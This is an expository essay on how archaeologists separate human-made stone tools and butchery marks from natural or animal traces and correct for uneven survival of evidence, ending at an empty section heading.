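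The test needs many stones, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20% of the scars in human collections have obtuse angles, and 45% of those in natural collections. One acute scar favours a human maker by 80 to 55, or about 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Ten scars, two of them obtuse, favour a human maker by about 4 to 1. A hundred scars, twenty of them obtuse, favour one by more than 900,000 to 1. The last figure is too high for a real collection, because scars on the same stone are not independent, but more scars still give stronger evidence. Warren measured the trimmed edge of the Niton flint at 70° to 85°, so anyone who applied Barnes's limit to that stone alone would have called it a tool.

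Holstrom-Loving checked the rule against four excavated sites in Italy where nobody doubts that people made the tools. She measured the angles on the flakes instead of the scars. The two angles add up to 180°, so an acute angle on the scar corresponds to an obtuse angle on the flake, and by Barnes's figures at least 75% of the flakes should have angles above 90°. At all four sites, more than 90% did.

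### Two hundred stones from many thousands

Barnes's test also requires a collection that nobody has picked over. In the 1960s the palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey encouraged excavations at Calico in California, where diggers found what he took to be very ancient tools. Haynes (1973), in *The Calico Site*, estimated that the gravel was at least 500,000 years old, far older than any accepted evidence of people in the Americas. By 1968 Leakey and his associates had selected about 200 pieces out of many thousands as man-made.

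The stones had travelled at least two miles in mudflows, among hard cobbles of the sort toolmakers use as hammers. Haynes thought it would be surprising if none of them looked like a tool. He found no clear boundary between the artefacts, the doubtful pieces and the rejects, and some stones in the reject piles looked as convincing as some in the catalogue. Experiments by Arthur Jelinek and others had shown that one blow could produce a type of flake that seemed to need two to four blows.

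Haynes proposed a fairer procedure, in which several specialists would each pick out the pieces they would accept without question if they came from a known archaeological site, and only pieces chosen by a majority would count. Investigators could then compare the counts from many small pits with the size and type of stones in each. If tool-like pieces turned up wherever the gravel had the right mixture of stones, they had probably formed naturally. The excavators had dug two control pits, but in a different deposit with much less of the flint-like stone, so finding few "tools" there proved little.

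Holstrom-Loving reports that the Calico collection failed Barnes's test, even though choosing tool-like pieces should have made it easier to pass. The dispute continued, and in *Calico Redux*, Hardaker (2009) examined more than 70,000 pieces and argued that the site contains dozens of repeated tool types and thousands of flakes that natural crushing would not explain. A sample of that size is an improvement on 200 chosen stones, but repetition is weaker evidence than it seems because Warren's flat-faced flints also repeatedly break into the same few shapes.

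### Flakes that nobody wanted

Barnes compared people with geological forces, but some other animals break stones too. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and others reported that wild bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil strike stones together and accidentally produce sharp flakes, much like those archaeologists attribute to early hominins. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

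In *Flake production* (2025), Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues then studied another species, the yellow-breasted capuchin, at Fazenda Matos, a farm in Brazil. Camera traps recorded the monkeys cracking nuts. A monkey stands upright, lifts a hammer stone to head height in both hands and brings it down hard on a nut resting on a rock, which serves as an anvil. When the hammer hits the anvil, pieces break off. The researchers identified 125 cracking sites and, at 11 of them, collected every stone artefact within a square metre around the anvil.

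Proffitt and colleagues found 357 pieces of stone. Of these, 24 were hammerstones or their remains, and the other 333 were flakes and fragments. Thirteen of the hammers had lost flakes of more than a centimetre, about nine each on average, often in overlapping rows along one edge. An archaeologist who found such a stone in ancient sediment might well call it a core, a block from which someone has struck flakes on purpose. One large flake had three small chips removed side by side from its edge, which archaeologists normally read as deliberate reshaping. The researchers think a monkey had reused the flake as a small hammer, though nobody saw this happen.

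The researchers compared these pieces with stones left by nut-cracking macaques at Lobi Bay in Thailand and with hominin tools, mainly from the Oldowan, the first widespread stone industry, which lasted from about 2.9 to 1.6 million years ago. Individual monkey flakes can fall within the Oldowan range. In a statistical comparison based on features such as core size and number of scars, the whole macaque collection also fell within that range. The capuchin collection fell within the range of the early Acheulean, a later industry that took considerably more skill. Capuchins lack that skill, but they use large stones, which leave large cores and flakes.

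Other features did separate the monkeys' collections from the Oldowan ones:

| Feature | Monkey nut-cracking | Oldowan |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the edge that received the blow | Larger and more variable, averaging 89° at Fazenda Matos | Smaller and more consistent |
| Faces of the block that lost flakes | Mostly one | More often two or several |
| Earlier scars on the outside of a flake | More often none | More common |
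| Flakes whose outside is all natural rind | More common | Less common |
| Size of flakes | More variable | Less variable |

The first of these is closely related to Barnes's angle. An average of 89° suggests that a large share of the edges were obtuse, as in his natural collections. The other differences also fit what the monkeys were doing. A person making flakes turns the block to find the next good edge, so later flakes carry the scars of earlier ones. A capuchin has no reason to turn its hammer this way, because it wants the nut rather than the flakes.

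Hominins also chose their materials. After about 2 million years ago, they often used fine-grained stone for flakes and harder stone for hammers. Even Oldowan cores from before then lack battering on their struck surfaces. Proffitt and colleagues conclude that the more signs of pounding a collection contains, the more likely pounding produced the flakes. Archaeologists would need further evidence to show that anyone wanted the flakes.

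The comparison with monkeys is least helpful for the earliest tools, where archaeologists need it most. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old according to their excavators, though other archaeologists have questioned the find. They show signs of both pounding and flaking, and their simple scar patterns resemble those the monkeys produce. If hominins cracked nuts and made flakes at the same spot, the debris from the two activities would mix, and averages for the whole collection might describe neither.

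### Watching traces form

The advantage of actualistic studies like these is that the cause of the trace is known. *Emergent technological variation in archaeological landscapes* (Reeves, Proffitt and colleagues, 2023) examines what the macaques at Lobi Bay leave behind over several years of cracking nuts. They do this in an abandoned oil palm plantation, where the researchers mapped 221 anvils. On one side of the valley the limestone is hard and even, and when it breaks it sometimes yields neat flakes. On the other side it is soft and full of cracks, so it shatters into angular lumps. The number of palm trees also varies from place to place.

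The result is dense and sparse patches containing different kinds of pieces, even though the macaques were cracking nuts everywhere. Archaeologists have often explained such differences at ancient sites by supposing that hominins did different things in different places.

Some archaeologists object that monkeys are poor models for hominins because their bodies, diets and evolutionary history differ. Reeves and colleagues answer that the work is valuable because it links a known activity to the material it produces, which does not require the monkeys to resemble hominins. This answer is convincing on whether pounding can produce a certain pattern, but less so on how often it did, since that depends on how hominins lived. Critics also point out that many ancient sites built up over far longer periods than anyone can observe.

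Warren had a similar worry about experiments in his own day. He thought they were good for learning how flint breaks, but that no one could imitate natural forces acting on huge quantities of stone over very long periods. One way to avoid this problem is to study stones from places where people could not have been. *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'?* (Eren, Lycett and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 stones from the Transantarctic Mountains that archaeologists would probably accept as tools if they came from anywhere else. No hominin lived in Antarctica in the Pliocene or during the ice ages, so natural forces almost certainly made them. Nobody recorded exactly where the stones lay, so it isn't clear which forces made them.

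Staged experiments can supply some of the missing detail. Eren and colleagues review one in which handlers led two elephants 50 times over about 4,300 pebbles and cobbles. The elephants modified 228 of them and produced 94 flakes more than a centimetre long. In another, three donkeys and a mare made 15 complete flakes while wearing down their hooves on flint and quartzite. A third team left 400 worked stones on a cold mountainside, and after five years frost had shattered only one. If that rate stayed constant, about 40% would shatter within a thousand years. This estimate rests on a single broken stone and could easily be several times too high or too low, so it is mainly useful as an illustration that a process too slow to notice can still produce a lot of debris.

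### Using a stone that nobody made

Eren and colleagues suggest that if naturally sharp stones were plentiful, hominins may have cut with them long before anyone made one. Archaeologists usually assume that nobody used a sharp stone they identify as natural. On this hypothesis, hominins already needed sharp edges and learned to strike flakes by copying the stones they found. A rival hypothesis is that they noticed the sharp flakes that broke off by accident when they pounded food, which is why the capuchins interest archaeologists.

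The copying hypothesis is plausible, and sharp natural fragments occur near Oldowan sites in Kenya. But the evidence so far mostly shows that such stones were available, and finding them near tools does not show that anyone picked them up. At Sare-Abururu, one of these sites, a cobble had split into five sharp pieces right beside the tools, but probably after the hominins had left.

If hominins did use such stones, whether a stone was made and whether it was used are separate questions, and we can answer only the first from its shape. The best evidence of use might be on whatever the stone cut. Bones from Dikika in Ethiopia, more than 3.3 million years old, have marks that some researchers interpret as signs of butchery. Others dispute this because bones can get scratched in many ways.

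### Marks on bone

In the early 1980s, researchers thought they could recognise a stone tool's cut mark on bone by its V-shaped groove with fine parallel scratches inside. Later studies showed that trampling bones into gritty soil can produce the same features, that crocodiles and vultures can leave similar marks, and that stone tools also leave grooves of other shapes. Yonatan Sahle and colleagues argued from the crocodile evidence that many supposed cut marks on very old bones can't be safely attributed to tools.

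In *Distinguishing butchery cut marks from crocodile bite marks through machine learning methods*, Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano (2018) replied that the overlap disappears when researchers consider many features together. They used marks of known origin: 351 cuts made with stone flakes, 224 trampling marks and 58 crocodile tooth marks. They described each mark by 17 features, including other marks nearby on the bone, and trained eight kinds of computer program to tell them apart. All eight classified more than 96% of the test marks correctly, and five scored 100%. Those five still scored above 99% when given only the features of the mark itself.

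Later critics doubted that such accuracy would carry over to worn fossils, and the test itself also has a problem. The 633 marks were too few for the researchers' purposes, so they enlarged the sample to 10,000 by drawing from it repeatedly, and each mark appeared about 16 times on average. They set aside 30% for testing only after doing this, so almost every mark in the test had exact copies among the training examples. One of the programs with a perfect score classifies a mark by finding the most similar training examples, so it only had to find the copies. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the programs would classify a new mark.

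One of the three programs that scored below 100% was right about 97% of the time overall but recognised only 59% of the crocodile marks. Crocodile marks were rare in the sample, so missing many of them barely lowered the program's overall accuracy.

None of this shows that Sahle and colleagues were right. Earlier experiments that combined a dozen or more microscopic features separated trampling from cut marks in over 90% of cases, and a similar method that included hyena and crocodile marks succeeded in over 80%. But these experiments also used fresh marks, each made by a single process. An ancient bone may have lain in a river, or animals may have trampled it after a hominin cut it. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano acknowledge that no experiments have tested such combinations and that their accuracy may not hold for fossils.

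Their best evidence against crocodiles at FLK Zinj, the site in Tanzania's Olduvai Gorge where researchers first identified ancient butchery marks, doesn't depend on the programs. Crocodile teeth have a sharp ridge that leaves at least one distinctively shaped mark on between 75% and 82% of the bones crocodiles bite. No bone at FLK Zinj has such a mark. If crocodiles had bitten just ten of the bones, and each had a 75% chance of showing one, the chance of finding none would be about one in a million. This doesn't settle the origin of any single groove, and a crocodile may still have bitten one or two bones, but it makes crocodiles a very unlikely explanation for the collection as a whole.

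Emmitt, Masoud-Ansari and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for stone artifact identification*, trained a program to tell artefacts from natural rocks, using photographs of 3,868 artefacts and 2,901 rocks. On 965 held-back photographs, it matched the original human classification every time and did better than two specialists working from the same pictures. The team noticed that the program might learn to recognise the white background of the laboratory photographs, which included most of the rocks, so they photographed 1,442 rocks on sand. But about four-fifths of the rocks were basalt and none of the artefacts were, so the program could have done very well just by recognising basalt. The rocks were also unmodified. Sorting such rocks from tools is useful when an excavation produces tens of thousands of stones, but a classifier would need to recognise natural stones that had lost flakes,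 which were the subject of the eolith dispute.

### Comparing a find with the likely accident

The working standard that came out of these disputes is to find out what an unintended process would leave, compare that with the whole collection, and ask whether each explanation fits the place where the collection was found. Ellen and Muthana describe how Peacock did this in 1991 with flints from Kirmington, near the Humber. He compared them with material from two known archaeological sites and with a random sample of 50 eoliths, now used as examples of natural breakage. The Kirmington flints had enough features of struck flakes to make a strong case that some were artefacts.

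The standard can therefore identify real tools as well as rule out false ones. During a survey south of Rome, Holstrom-Loving and colleagues found worn flakes on a fossil beach about 90,000 years old. At first they thought the flakes were natural and kept them as curiosities. Then they noticed that nearly all had a prepared striking surface and the scars of earlier flakes, like tools found elsewhere in the area. A beach of well-rounded pebbles was very unlikely to produce that combination repeatedly, so they concluded that somebody had struck the flakes. That leaves open whether the flakes came out as intended.

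Context can also mislead. The same team counted whole pebbles as artefacts when they lay away from the fossil beaches, reasoning that somebody must have carried them there. Years later they realised that no one had mapped how far the beaches extended underground, so some of the pebbles may never have moved.

Sometimes the comparison is inconclusive. At Lagar Velho, a rock shelter in Portugal used during the last ice age, excavators found cobbles with a single flake missing. Somebody may have struck them to test the stone, or they may have fallen from the cliff and chipped on landing. The cobbles are most common below the edge of the overhang, where falling stones would land. The study *Refits, cobbles, and fire* treats this as a case of equifinality, in which different processes can produce the same result, and does not rule out that people struck some of the cobbles.

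## How does uneven survival distort the record, and can it be corrected?

Even after separating tools from natural stones and cut bones from gnawed ones, an archaeologist has only the pieces that survived. In *Taphonomy*, the Soviet palaeontologist Ivan Efremov (1940) named and defined a new field to study how animal remains pass from the living world into rock. He complained that his colleagues based theories of evolution on fossils as if these gave a complete picture of past life, when nearly every fossil bed was an accidental selection.

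Flowing water carries small bones farther than large ones, so a deposit may contain only small bones or only large ones. Efremov also described how palaeontologists had long taken the small amphibians in coal deposits from Bohemia to Canada for the typical land animals of the late Carboniferous. They were amazed when large and more advanced ones turned up in older English rocks. His explanation was that the coal deposits had once been pools in a marshy forest, full of larvae and young. On the Little Northern Dvina river in Russia, two neighbouring deposits contained the same heavy reptile, *Scutosaurus*, but the animals in one of them had unusually thick bones. Excavators happened to find the normal skeletons first. Efremov pointed out that if they had found the others first, they would have thought thick bones were typical.

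What researchers find also depends on where they can look. *The Nature of the Fossil Record* describes a simple correspondence between how much sediment survives from a geological period and how many fossil species palaeontologists know from it. Some of the apparent rises and falls in the diversity of life may therefore reflect differences in how much rock survives from each period.

### What people do to their own traces

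Taphonomy did not really become a discipline within archaeology until the 1980s, according to *Quaternary taphonomy* (Blasco 2022), but Michael Schiffer had already raised a related problem in *Archaeological Context and Systemic Context* (1972). Many archaeologists at the time assumed that objects lay where people had used them, so a map of the finds was also a map of the activities. Schiffer objected that this is often false, because people move, mend, reuse and throw away their belongings.

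Schiffer distinguished an object's systemic context, in which it is part of a living society, from its archaeological context, which begins when it drops out of use. He called things discarded where they were used primary refuse, and things discarded elsewhere, such as at a dump, secondary refuse. People may also leave usable things behind when they abandon a place. Schiffer predicted that people in larger and more intensively occupied settlements would leave less of their rubbish where they worked. At a hunting camp most things stay where they fell, whereas people in a modern city carry almost everything away.

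Even a complete rubbish heap would give misleading counts. People in many societies grind grain with a hand-held stone (a mano) on a stone slab (a metate). They use one mano with one metate, but manos wear out faster, so the heap may contain six or eight manos for every metate. The counts reflect how often people replaced each tool, not how often they used it. Schiffer suspected that ritual objects last longer than ordinary ones, in which case a society could hold ceremonies often and leave hardly any trace of them in its rubbish.

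Archaeologists now follow Schiffer in separating the cultural processes that form a site from the natural ones. His *Formation Processes of the Archaeological Record* lists cultural processes that include reuse, deposition and reclamation, in which people take back what someone had discarded. The natural processes include rot, erosion and burrowing by animals. The two kinds require different background knowledge. Soil chemistry helps to predict which bones will dissolve, but not whether people burned their rubbish first.

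### Correcting a count

In an invented example, the people at a camp used 100 stone blades to cut wood and another 100 to cut meat. Centuries later, identifiable traces of wood remain on 60 of the first group, and traces of meat on 15 of the second. An analyst who examines all the blades concludes that the camp's inhabitants cut wood four times as often as they cut meat.

If the analyst knows the survival rates, the correction is easy. Dividing each count by its rate gives 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 and 15 ÷ 0.15 = 100. The same correction works directly on the ratio:

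true ratio of wood to meat = ratio found × (survival rate of meat traces ÷ survival rate of wood traces)

Here that is 4 × (0.15 ÷ 0.6), or 1. But the analyst usually knows the rates only roughly. They might know, for example, that 40% to 80% of wood traces survive and 5% to 30% of meat traces do.

| Wood traces surviving | Meat traces surviving | Blades used on wood | Blades used on meat | Ratio, wood to meat |
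|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 5% | 75 | 300 | 1 to 4 |
| 40% | 30% | 150 | 50 | 3 to 1 |

The same 75 blades are now consistent with either a camp that cut meat four times as often as wood or one that cut wood three times as often as meat. Excavating ten times as many blades wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the survival rates. Better estimates of those rates would narrow it, even if they were inexact. To show that woodworking was more common, we only need to establish that wood traces are less than four times as likely to survive as meat traces. If either kind of trace never survives, no correction is possible.

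Residues on stone tools survive unequally. *Examining the effect of post-depositional processes on the preservation and identification* (Cnuts and Rots, 2024) reviews experiments in which wood and starch lasted better than bone and muscle, and in which meat and blood survived especially poorly. Yet many archaeologists report meat and blood on ancient tools. To find out how fast such traces decay in a temperate climate, Cnuts and Rots used 26 flint blades on soft animal tissue and 26 on fresh wood, left them on the floor of a pine forest, and collected one of each kind every two weeks. They also buried tools in four different settings for three years. Microbes and soil acidity caused most of the decay, but some residues survived in places where archaeologists had thought they could not.

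A single survival rate for meat or wood is therefore unlikely to hold across sites. The formula also leaves out traces that arrive later. Soil can leave starch on a tool, and a river can leave fish scales, and an analyst may mistake either for evidence of use.

### Heads, feet and hunters' choices

The best-known dispute over uneven survival concerns which parts of a carcass hunters chose to carry home. Hunters who kill a large animal far from home can't always carry all of it. If archaeologists could infer what they chose to take from the bones at the camp, they would learn something about what the hunters wanted. In 1978 Lewis Binford published indices that ranked the parts of a carcass by how much food they yield, so that archaeologists could compare the ranking with the bones they found.

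*Frequencies of Skeletal Parts* (Lyman 2014) describes the number of each skeletal part as one of the most obvious properties of a collection of bones. Archaeologists compare these numbers with those in an intact skeleton. Every mammal has one skull and two thigh bones, so a site with ten skulls ought to have twenty thigh bones, and any shortfall needs an explanation. At some early sites, bones from the meatiest parts are scarce, while head and foot bones are plentiful. Some archaeologists, including Binford, thought this was because hominins had scavenged the carcasses after lions or hyenas had eaten the best parts. Others thought it showed which parts hominins had chosen to carry.

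R. Lee Lyman and Donald Grayson showed that both readings might be unnecessary. The least dense bones break down first. Vertebrae, ribs and the ends of limb bones are spongy and full of grease, so carnivores eat them, whereas teeth and the shafts of the long foot bones are hard. Many of the parts that people value most as food are also among the easiest to destroy. Hominins could have brought whole carcasses to a site, and hyenas could then have eaten most of the other parts, leaving mostly heads and feet. The surviving bones may therefore be about as likely under destruction as under choice (a likelihood ratio close to 1), although the two explanations imply very different hominin behavior.

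The way analysts counted made this worse. Many left out fragments of limb bone shaft because they are harder to identify than the ends, even though the shaft is the part that lasts. Anyone who counted only the ends would have recorded few thigh bones at a site that once had many.

Analysts can also use shafts to measure the destruction. If they can identify 40 thigh bones from their shafts, there should be 80 ends. If the bones arrived whole and only 20 ends turn up, three quarters of the ends have been lost, and the ribs and vertebrae are probably as badly depleted.

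### Counting only the parts that last

To correct for uneven survival, Curtis Marean, Naomi Cleghorn and their colleagues proposed leaving the fragile bones out of the argument. They sorted the skeleton into two groups. The high-survival group contains the skull, the lower jaw and, if the analyst counts the shafts, the main long bones of the limbs. The low-survival group contains the vertebrae, ribs, pelvis and shoulder blades, along with toe bones and other small bones that carnivores swallow. Only the high-survival group is supposed to be good evidence of what people carried.

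Using only high-survival bones leaves far fewer to work with. Faith and Gordon (2007), in *Skeletal element abundances in archaeofaunal assemblages*, used simulations to test how many are enough. They created four collections of 1,000 high-survival bones each, based on four different ways of choosing which body parts to carry. The table, which gives part of their set-up, shows roughly how many carcasses each other part represents for every 100 represented by a thigh bone.

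| Part | Food value (thigh = 100) | Only the best parts | In proportion to food value | As much as possible | Whole carcasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin bone | 63 | 15 | 63 | 96 | 100 |
| Upper foreleg bone | 37 | 4 | 37 | 84 | 100 |
| Skull | 9 | under 1 | 9 | 51 | 100 |

They then drew thousands of random samples from each collection and ran archaeologists' usual test, which checks whether the parts with more food value are also more common. For hunters who took as much as they could, 2% of 250-bone samples failed to show the preference for parts with more food value, compared with 49% of 50-bone samples. For hunters who brought back whole carcasses, about 11% of samples showed a preference that did not exist, regardless of sample size.

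Faith and Gordon recommend adding a measure of evenness, which is 1 when every part is equally well represented and falls towards 0 as one part dominates. It is 0.37 for hunters who took only the best parts and 0.84 for those who carried parts in proportion to their food value, but it barely separates the other two strategies, at 0.98 and 1. In samples of 50 bones, only the strategy of taking the best parts can still be distinguished from the others.

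Henry Bunn noticed that vertebrae, ribs and pelvises were scarce among the small-mammal bones from FLKN, a site in Olduvai Gorge, and concluded that hominins had selected the meaty limbs. But carnivores would have left the same pattern. When Faith and Gordon looked only at the 113 high-survival bones, they found the different types in very even numbers, with no clear relation to food value, which suggests that whole carcasses may have reached the site. That would make sense for small animals, especially if large predators nearby made it dangerous to stay and butcher them. Thigh bones are somewhat scarce, as scavenging might predict, but chance could explain that in a sample of this size. The results favour whole carcasses, though hunters who took as much as possible might have left a similar pattern.

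Counting only the bones that survive well does not always remove the evidence that people chose which parts to carry. At Porc-Epic Cave in Ethiopia, the frequencies of these bones are consistent with people carrying parts roughly in proportion to their food value, and at Die Kelders Cave in South Africa, with people taking as much as they could. The frequencies alone could not establish that humans collected most of the bones, but other evidence indicates that they did at both sites.

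But excluding the fragile parts leaves some of the original question unanswered, because skulls, jaws and leg bones can't show whether hunters carried the ribs. The division into two groups is also based mainly on what carnivores do, and Faith and Gordon acknowledge that few experiments link bone density to destruction by trampling or by chemicals in the soil. Finally, a bone's presence doesn't always mean that hunters wanted it, since they may carry an unwanted part because it is attached to a wanted one.

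A different remedy is to compare whole regions of the body instead of individual bones. *On in situ attrition and vertebrate body part profiles* (2002) reports that the head and the four limb regions have similar average densities and similar ranges, so destruction should affect them about equally. Comparing regions requires fewer assumptions about how each bone survives, but it can't reveal a choice between two bones in the same region.

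### Scars on the survivors

With human skeletons, uneven survival begins before death. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues described what they called the osteological paradox. Archaeologists had often inferred the health of a past population from the proportion of skeletons with lesions, abnormal patches of bone that illness or malnutrition can cause. But a lesion takes time to form, so a person who has one survived at least the first part of the illness. In *From Optimism to Opportunity*, McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write that "it is possible for healthier populations to leave behind sicker looking skeletons."

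Suppose the same fever strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the poorer village, 80 die within days, before their bones can react, and 20 recover with scarred bones. In the better-fed village, 20 die that quickly and 80 recover with scars. All of them are eventually buried in their village cemeteries, where archaeologists find scars on 20% of the poorer group and 80% of the better-fed group. Skeletons from a third village that never had the fever would have no scars, so they would look more like those from the poorer village, where the fever killed the most children.

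Wood and colleagues identified three reasons why cemeteries give a misleading picture of a population's health. First, people differ in how easily they fall ill and die, often in ways that leave no mark on the skeleton. Second, people who die at a given age are on average sicker than those who live past it, so a cemetery is a poor sample of the people who were alive. Third, migration and changing birth rates alter the mix of ages among the dead. A village with many births will bury many children even if its health hasn't changed.

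McFadden and colleagues find that most researchers who cite the paradox mention it as a general limitation and then carry on as before. Some mention it only when their results are surprising, which is a misuse because the alternative explanations are just as possible when the results are expected.

One better approach is to record whether a lesion had healed, not only whether it is present. Sharon DeWitte found that people in medieval London with healed lesions on the surface of their bones tended to survive longer than their peers, while people with active lesions tended to die sooner. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because healing takes time, but it does show that counting both kinds together would confuse recovery with illness. Another approach compares the ages at which people with and without a mark died. The same marks can indicate weakness or resilience, depending on the population.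 McFadden and colleagues cite one study in which people with at least one sign of stress had a higher risk of death, and another, of children in medieval Ireland, in which those with more signs survived longer.

Researchers have recently begun to use agent-based models, computer simulations in which many individuals follow simple rules. The simulated people are born, fall ill, form lesions and die, and the researcher examines the cemetery they leave. Unlike an archaeologist, the researcher knows how healthy the population was. By running the model thousands of times with different values for hidden factors, such as frailty or how fast lesions form, the researcher can see which factors change the cemetery and which combinations of values produce the same cemetery. Amy Anderson and DeWitte (2026) used this method to study how lesion formation affects the relation between lesions and age at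 death.

Like the invented blade calculation, this approach replaces an unknown rate with a range and works out the consequences, but on a larger scale. It has the same limits. McFadden and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce a real cemetery and still be wrong, and that simulations test only the explanations researchers thought to include. They are optimistic that ancient DNA and other evidence will help researchers choose between the remaining explanations. So far, though, the models have done more to show how wide the range is than to establish how healthy a particular population was.

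### Patterns that nobody planned

Most deposits combine many episodes, an effect called time-averaging, but the examples so far treat a deposit as the product of one group of people behaving in one way. Efremov noticed that palaeontologists grouped together all the land animals of the Permian, a period that lasted 40 million years on the dates he used. The result looked like a rich and varied fauna, but many of the animals had never lived at the same time.

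Time-averaging can also make it look as if hunters made a choice that they didn't make. Suppose hunters at a cave brought back whole carcasses for a century, their descendants brought back only the best parts for another century, and both groups left the same number of thigh bones. If the layers mix, Faith and Gordon's figures imply that for every 100 carcasses represented by a thigh bone there will be about 58 represented by a shin bone, 52 by an upper foreleg bone and 50 by a skull. An archaeologist might conclude that the hunters had a mild preference for thighs, although no hunter in either century did.

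Furlan (2026), in *Revising the concepts of systemic context and archaeological context*, criticises Schiffer's scheme for leaving time out. He proposes treating a site as a series of time slices, each as thin as the dating allows, with its own living society and deposits. This would at least show when a pattern combines several periods. A single slice can still contain things of different ages, though, because people live among old things. When Cicero walked through the Roman Forum, he passed buildings of many ages, and a perfect record of that day would still contain objects made for purposes long forgotten.

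### When missing evidence counts

These cases support describing how a deposit formed before interpreting its contents. Brönnimann, Wimmer and colleagues (2020), in *One man's trash is another man's treasure*, followed this order at Basel-Gasfabrik, a Swiss settlement from the second and early first centuries BC. They recorded 21 features of the pottery, animal bones and soil, such as gnawing, burning and worn surfaces, and linked each one to the processes that could cause it. The finds in one large pit were uniformly well preserved, so people had probably filled it quickly. Exposure had badly damaged the finds from the open layers. Other evidence pointed to heaps in which the inhabitants probably stored waste for later use. Most pits like the large one were probably storage pits or cellars that the inhabitants later filled with material from elsewhere, so an archaeologist who ignored these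 differences in preservation might have mistaken the pit's contents for evidence of what people did there.

The house floors at the same site had no debris directly on them, probably because the inhabitants swept or covered them, so the bare floors are not evidence that nobody worked indoors. Schiffer advised archaeologists to be sceptical of any claim that an activity was rare or absent until they had considered how often people replaced the objects involved and where they threw them away.

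The absence of a trace is stronger evidence when the trace was more likely to survive. Suppose an analyst finds no meat residue on any blade from the invented camp. If ten of the blades had cut meat, and each had a 60% chance of keeping a trace, the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 10,000, so the absence would be strong evidence that people had not used ten blades that way. If each blade's chance was 15%, the probability would be about 1 in 5. If it was 1%, the probability would be about 9 in 10, and the analyst would learn almost nothing from the absence.

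The percentage has to cover discovery as well as survival. If 60% of the traces survive but the analyst recognises only a quarter of those, the chance of finding any one trace is 15%. A gap in a computer log needs the same check, because the log may never have recorded that kind of event. The calculation also assumes that each blade keeps or loses its traces independently, but ten blades in the same patch of acid soil may all have lost theirs together.

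## How much can objects reveal about what their makers had in mind?

In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked the things archaeologists want to know by how hard they are to infer from objects without written records. How people made things is the easiest, and how they got their food is fairly easy. Their social and political arrangements are considerably harder, and their religion is hardest of all. Archaeologists call this Hawkes's ladder. The idea behind it is that stone breaks the same way for everybody and everybody has to eat, so physics and ecology limit how people could have made things and got food, while nothing comparable limits what they could have believed.

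If the ladder is right, archaeologists should be able to work out what shape a person chipping a flint was aiming for, but should struggle to say why a group put its dead in a cave.

### Binford's caution and Hodder's reply

From the 1960s, processual archaeologists tried to make their discipline more like a natural science, and most of them stayed near the bottom of the ladder. According to Currie and Killin's *From Things to Thinking*, they concentrated on food and settlement because they wanted safe inferences. Lewis Binford, their leading figure, was less restrictive in principle. He argued that social organisation and ideology are so closely tied to subsistence that archaeologists might learn something about them by studying it.

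Ian Hodder led the reaction, which became known as post-processual archaeology. He argued that people act on what things mean to them, so an archaeologist who leaves meaning out can't fully explain even ordinary actions. Among the Nuba of Sudan, where Hodder did fieldwork, what people threw away and where they threw it depended partly on their ideas about dirt and purity. An archaeologist who reconstructs a group's diet from its rubbish is therefore already assuming something about such ideas, perhaps without noticing, so inferences about diet, lower on the ladder, depend partly on inferences about beliefs, higher up.

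This is a good objection to the ladder, but it doesn't explain how to find out what people 50,000 years ago thought about dirt. Colin Renfrew, who wanted a scientific archaeology of the mind, accused the post-processualists of "entirely imaginative and unbridled exercises". According to Chapman and Wylie, archaeologists who accept only irreproachable claims may have to abandon the questions that make the subject worth studying, while those who go further may offer only speculation. Chapman and Wylie think the dispute lasted so long because both sides framed it in terms of certainty, when archaeological evidence only makes a claim more or less credible.

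On that view, the subject of a claim matters less than whether rival explanations would have left different traces. A claim about religion with a likelihood ratio of 20 is better supported by the evidence than a claim about toolmaking with a ratio of 1.

### Three readings of a scraper

Neanderthals made most of the stone tools that archaeologists call Mousterian, which were common in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Many are scrapers, flakes with one or more edges trimmed by removing a row of small chips. In the 1950s the French prehistorian François Bordes sorted Mousterian tools into 63 types, about 20 of them scrapers, which he distinguished by the shape and position of the trimmed edges. When he compared the proportions of each type from layer to layer, a few combinations recurred. He concluded that each belonged to a different people with its own toolmaking tradition,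 and that these peoples had lived near one another for tens of thousands of years without mixing much.

Lewis and Sally Binford thought it unlikely that neighbours would stay so distinct for so long. In 1966 they used a statistical method to find which types of tool tended to occur together, and interpreted the groups as toolkits for different jobs, such as butchering animals or working wood. If so, the same people could have left different combinations of tools in different places.

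In the 1980s Harold Dibble questioned the assumption, shared by Bordes and the Binfords, that the shape of a scraper was the shape somebody had wanted. He argued that many of the scrapers Bordes had counted as separate types were stages in the life of one tool. When a scraper goes blunt, its owner sharpens it by chipping more stone off the edge, which makes the tool smaller and changes its outline. A scraper with one trimmed edge becomes a double scraper when its owner starts on the other side. After more sharpening the two edges may meet in a point, forming a convergent scraper.

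The argument is testable because sharpening usually leaves the platform intact, the small surface that was struck to detach the flake from its block. Flakes with large platforms tend to have been large originally. Transverse scrapers, which have their trimmed edge opposite the platform, turned out to be small for their platforms, as expected if their owners had sharpened away much of the stone.

In an invented example, one group uses two camps for the same work. Flint lies all around the first camp, so people throw a scraper away after sharpening it once. The second camp is a day's walk from any flint, so they sharpen each scraper until it is too small to hold. The first camp will contain mostly single-edged scrapers and the second mostly convergent ones. The difference comes from the distance to the flint, but Bordes would have attributed it to two peoples and the Binfords to two kinds of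 work.

Steven Kuhn showed in 1992 that the shape of the original flake, as well as resharpening, affects which type of scraper it becomes, since short, wide flakes tend to be trimmed along their far edge. Early microscopic studies of wear gave little support to the Binfords' view that tool types reflect tasks, because they found little match between a tool's type and the material it was used on. Traditions and tasks may both have made some difference, but we can't tell how much from the proportions of finished types.

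The chips along the edge are good evidence that somebody wanted a sharp edge, but poor evidence that anybody wanted a convergent scraper, because archaeologists find the tool in the shape it had when its owner discarded it. This was a question about technique, the easiest kind to answer on Hawkes's ladder of inference, yet specialists who agreed about how the stone had broken still disagreed for decades about what the knappers had been trying to make.

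### Was the last flake the one they wanted?

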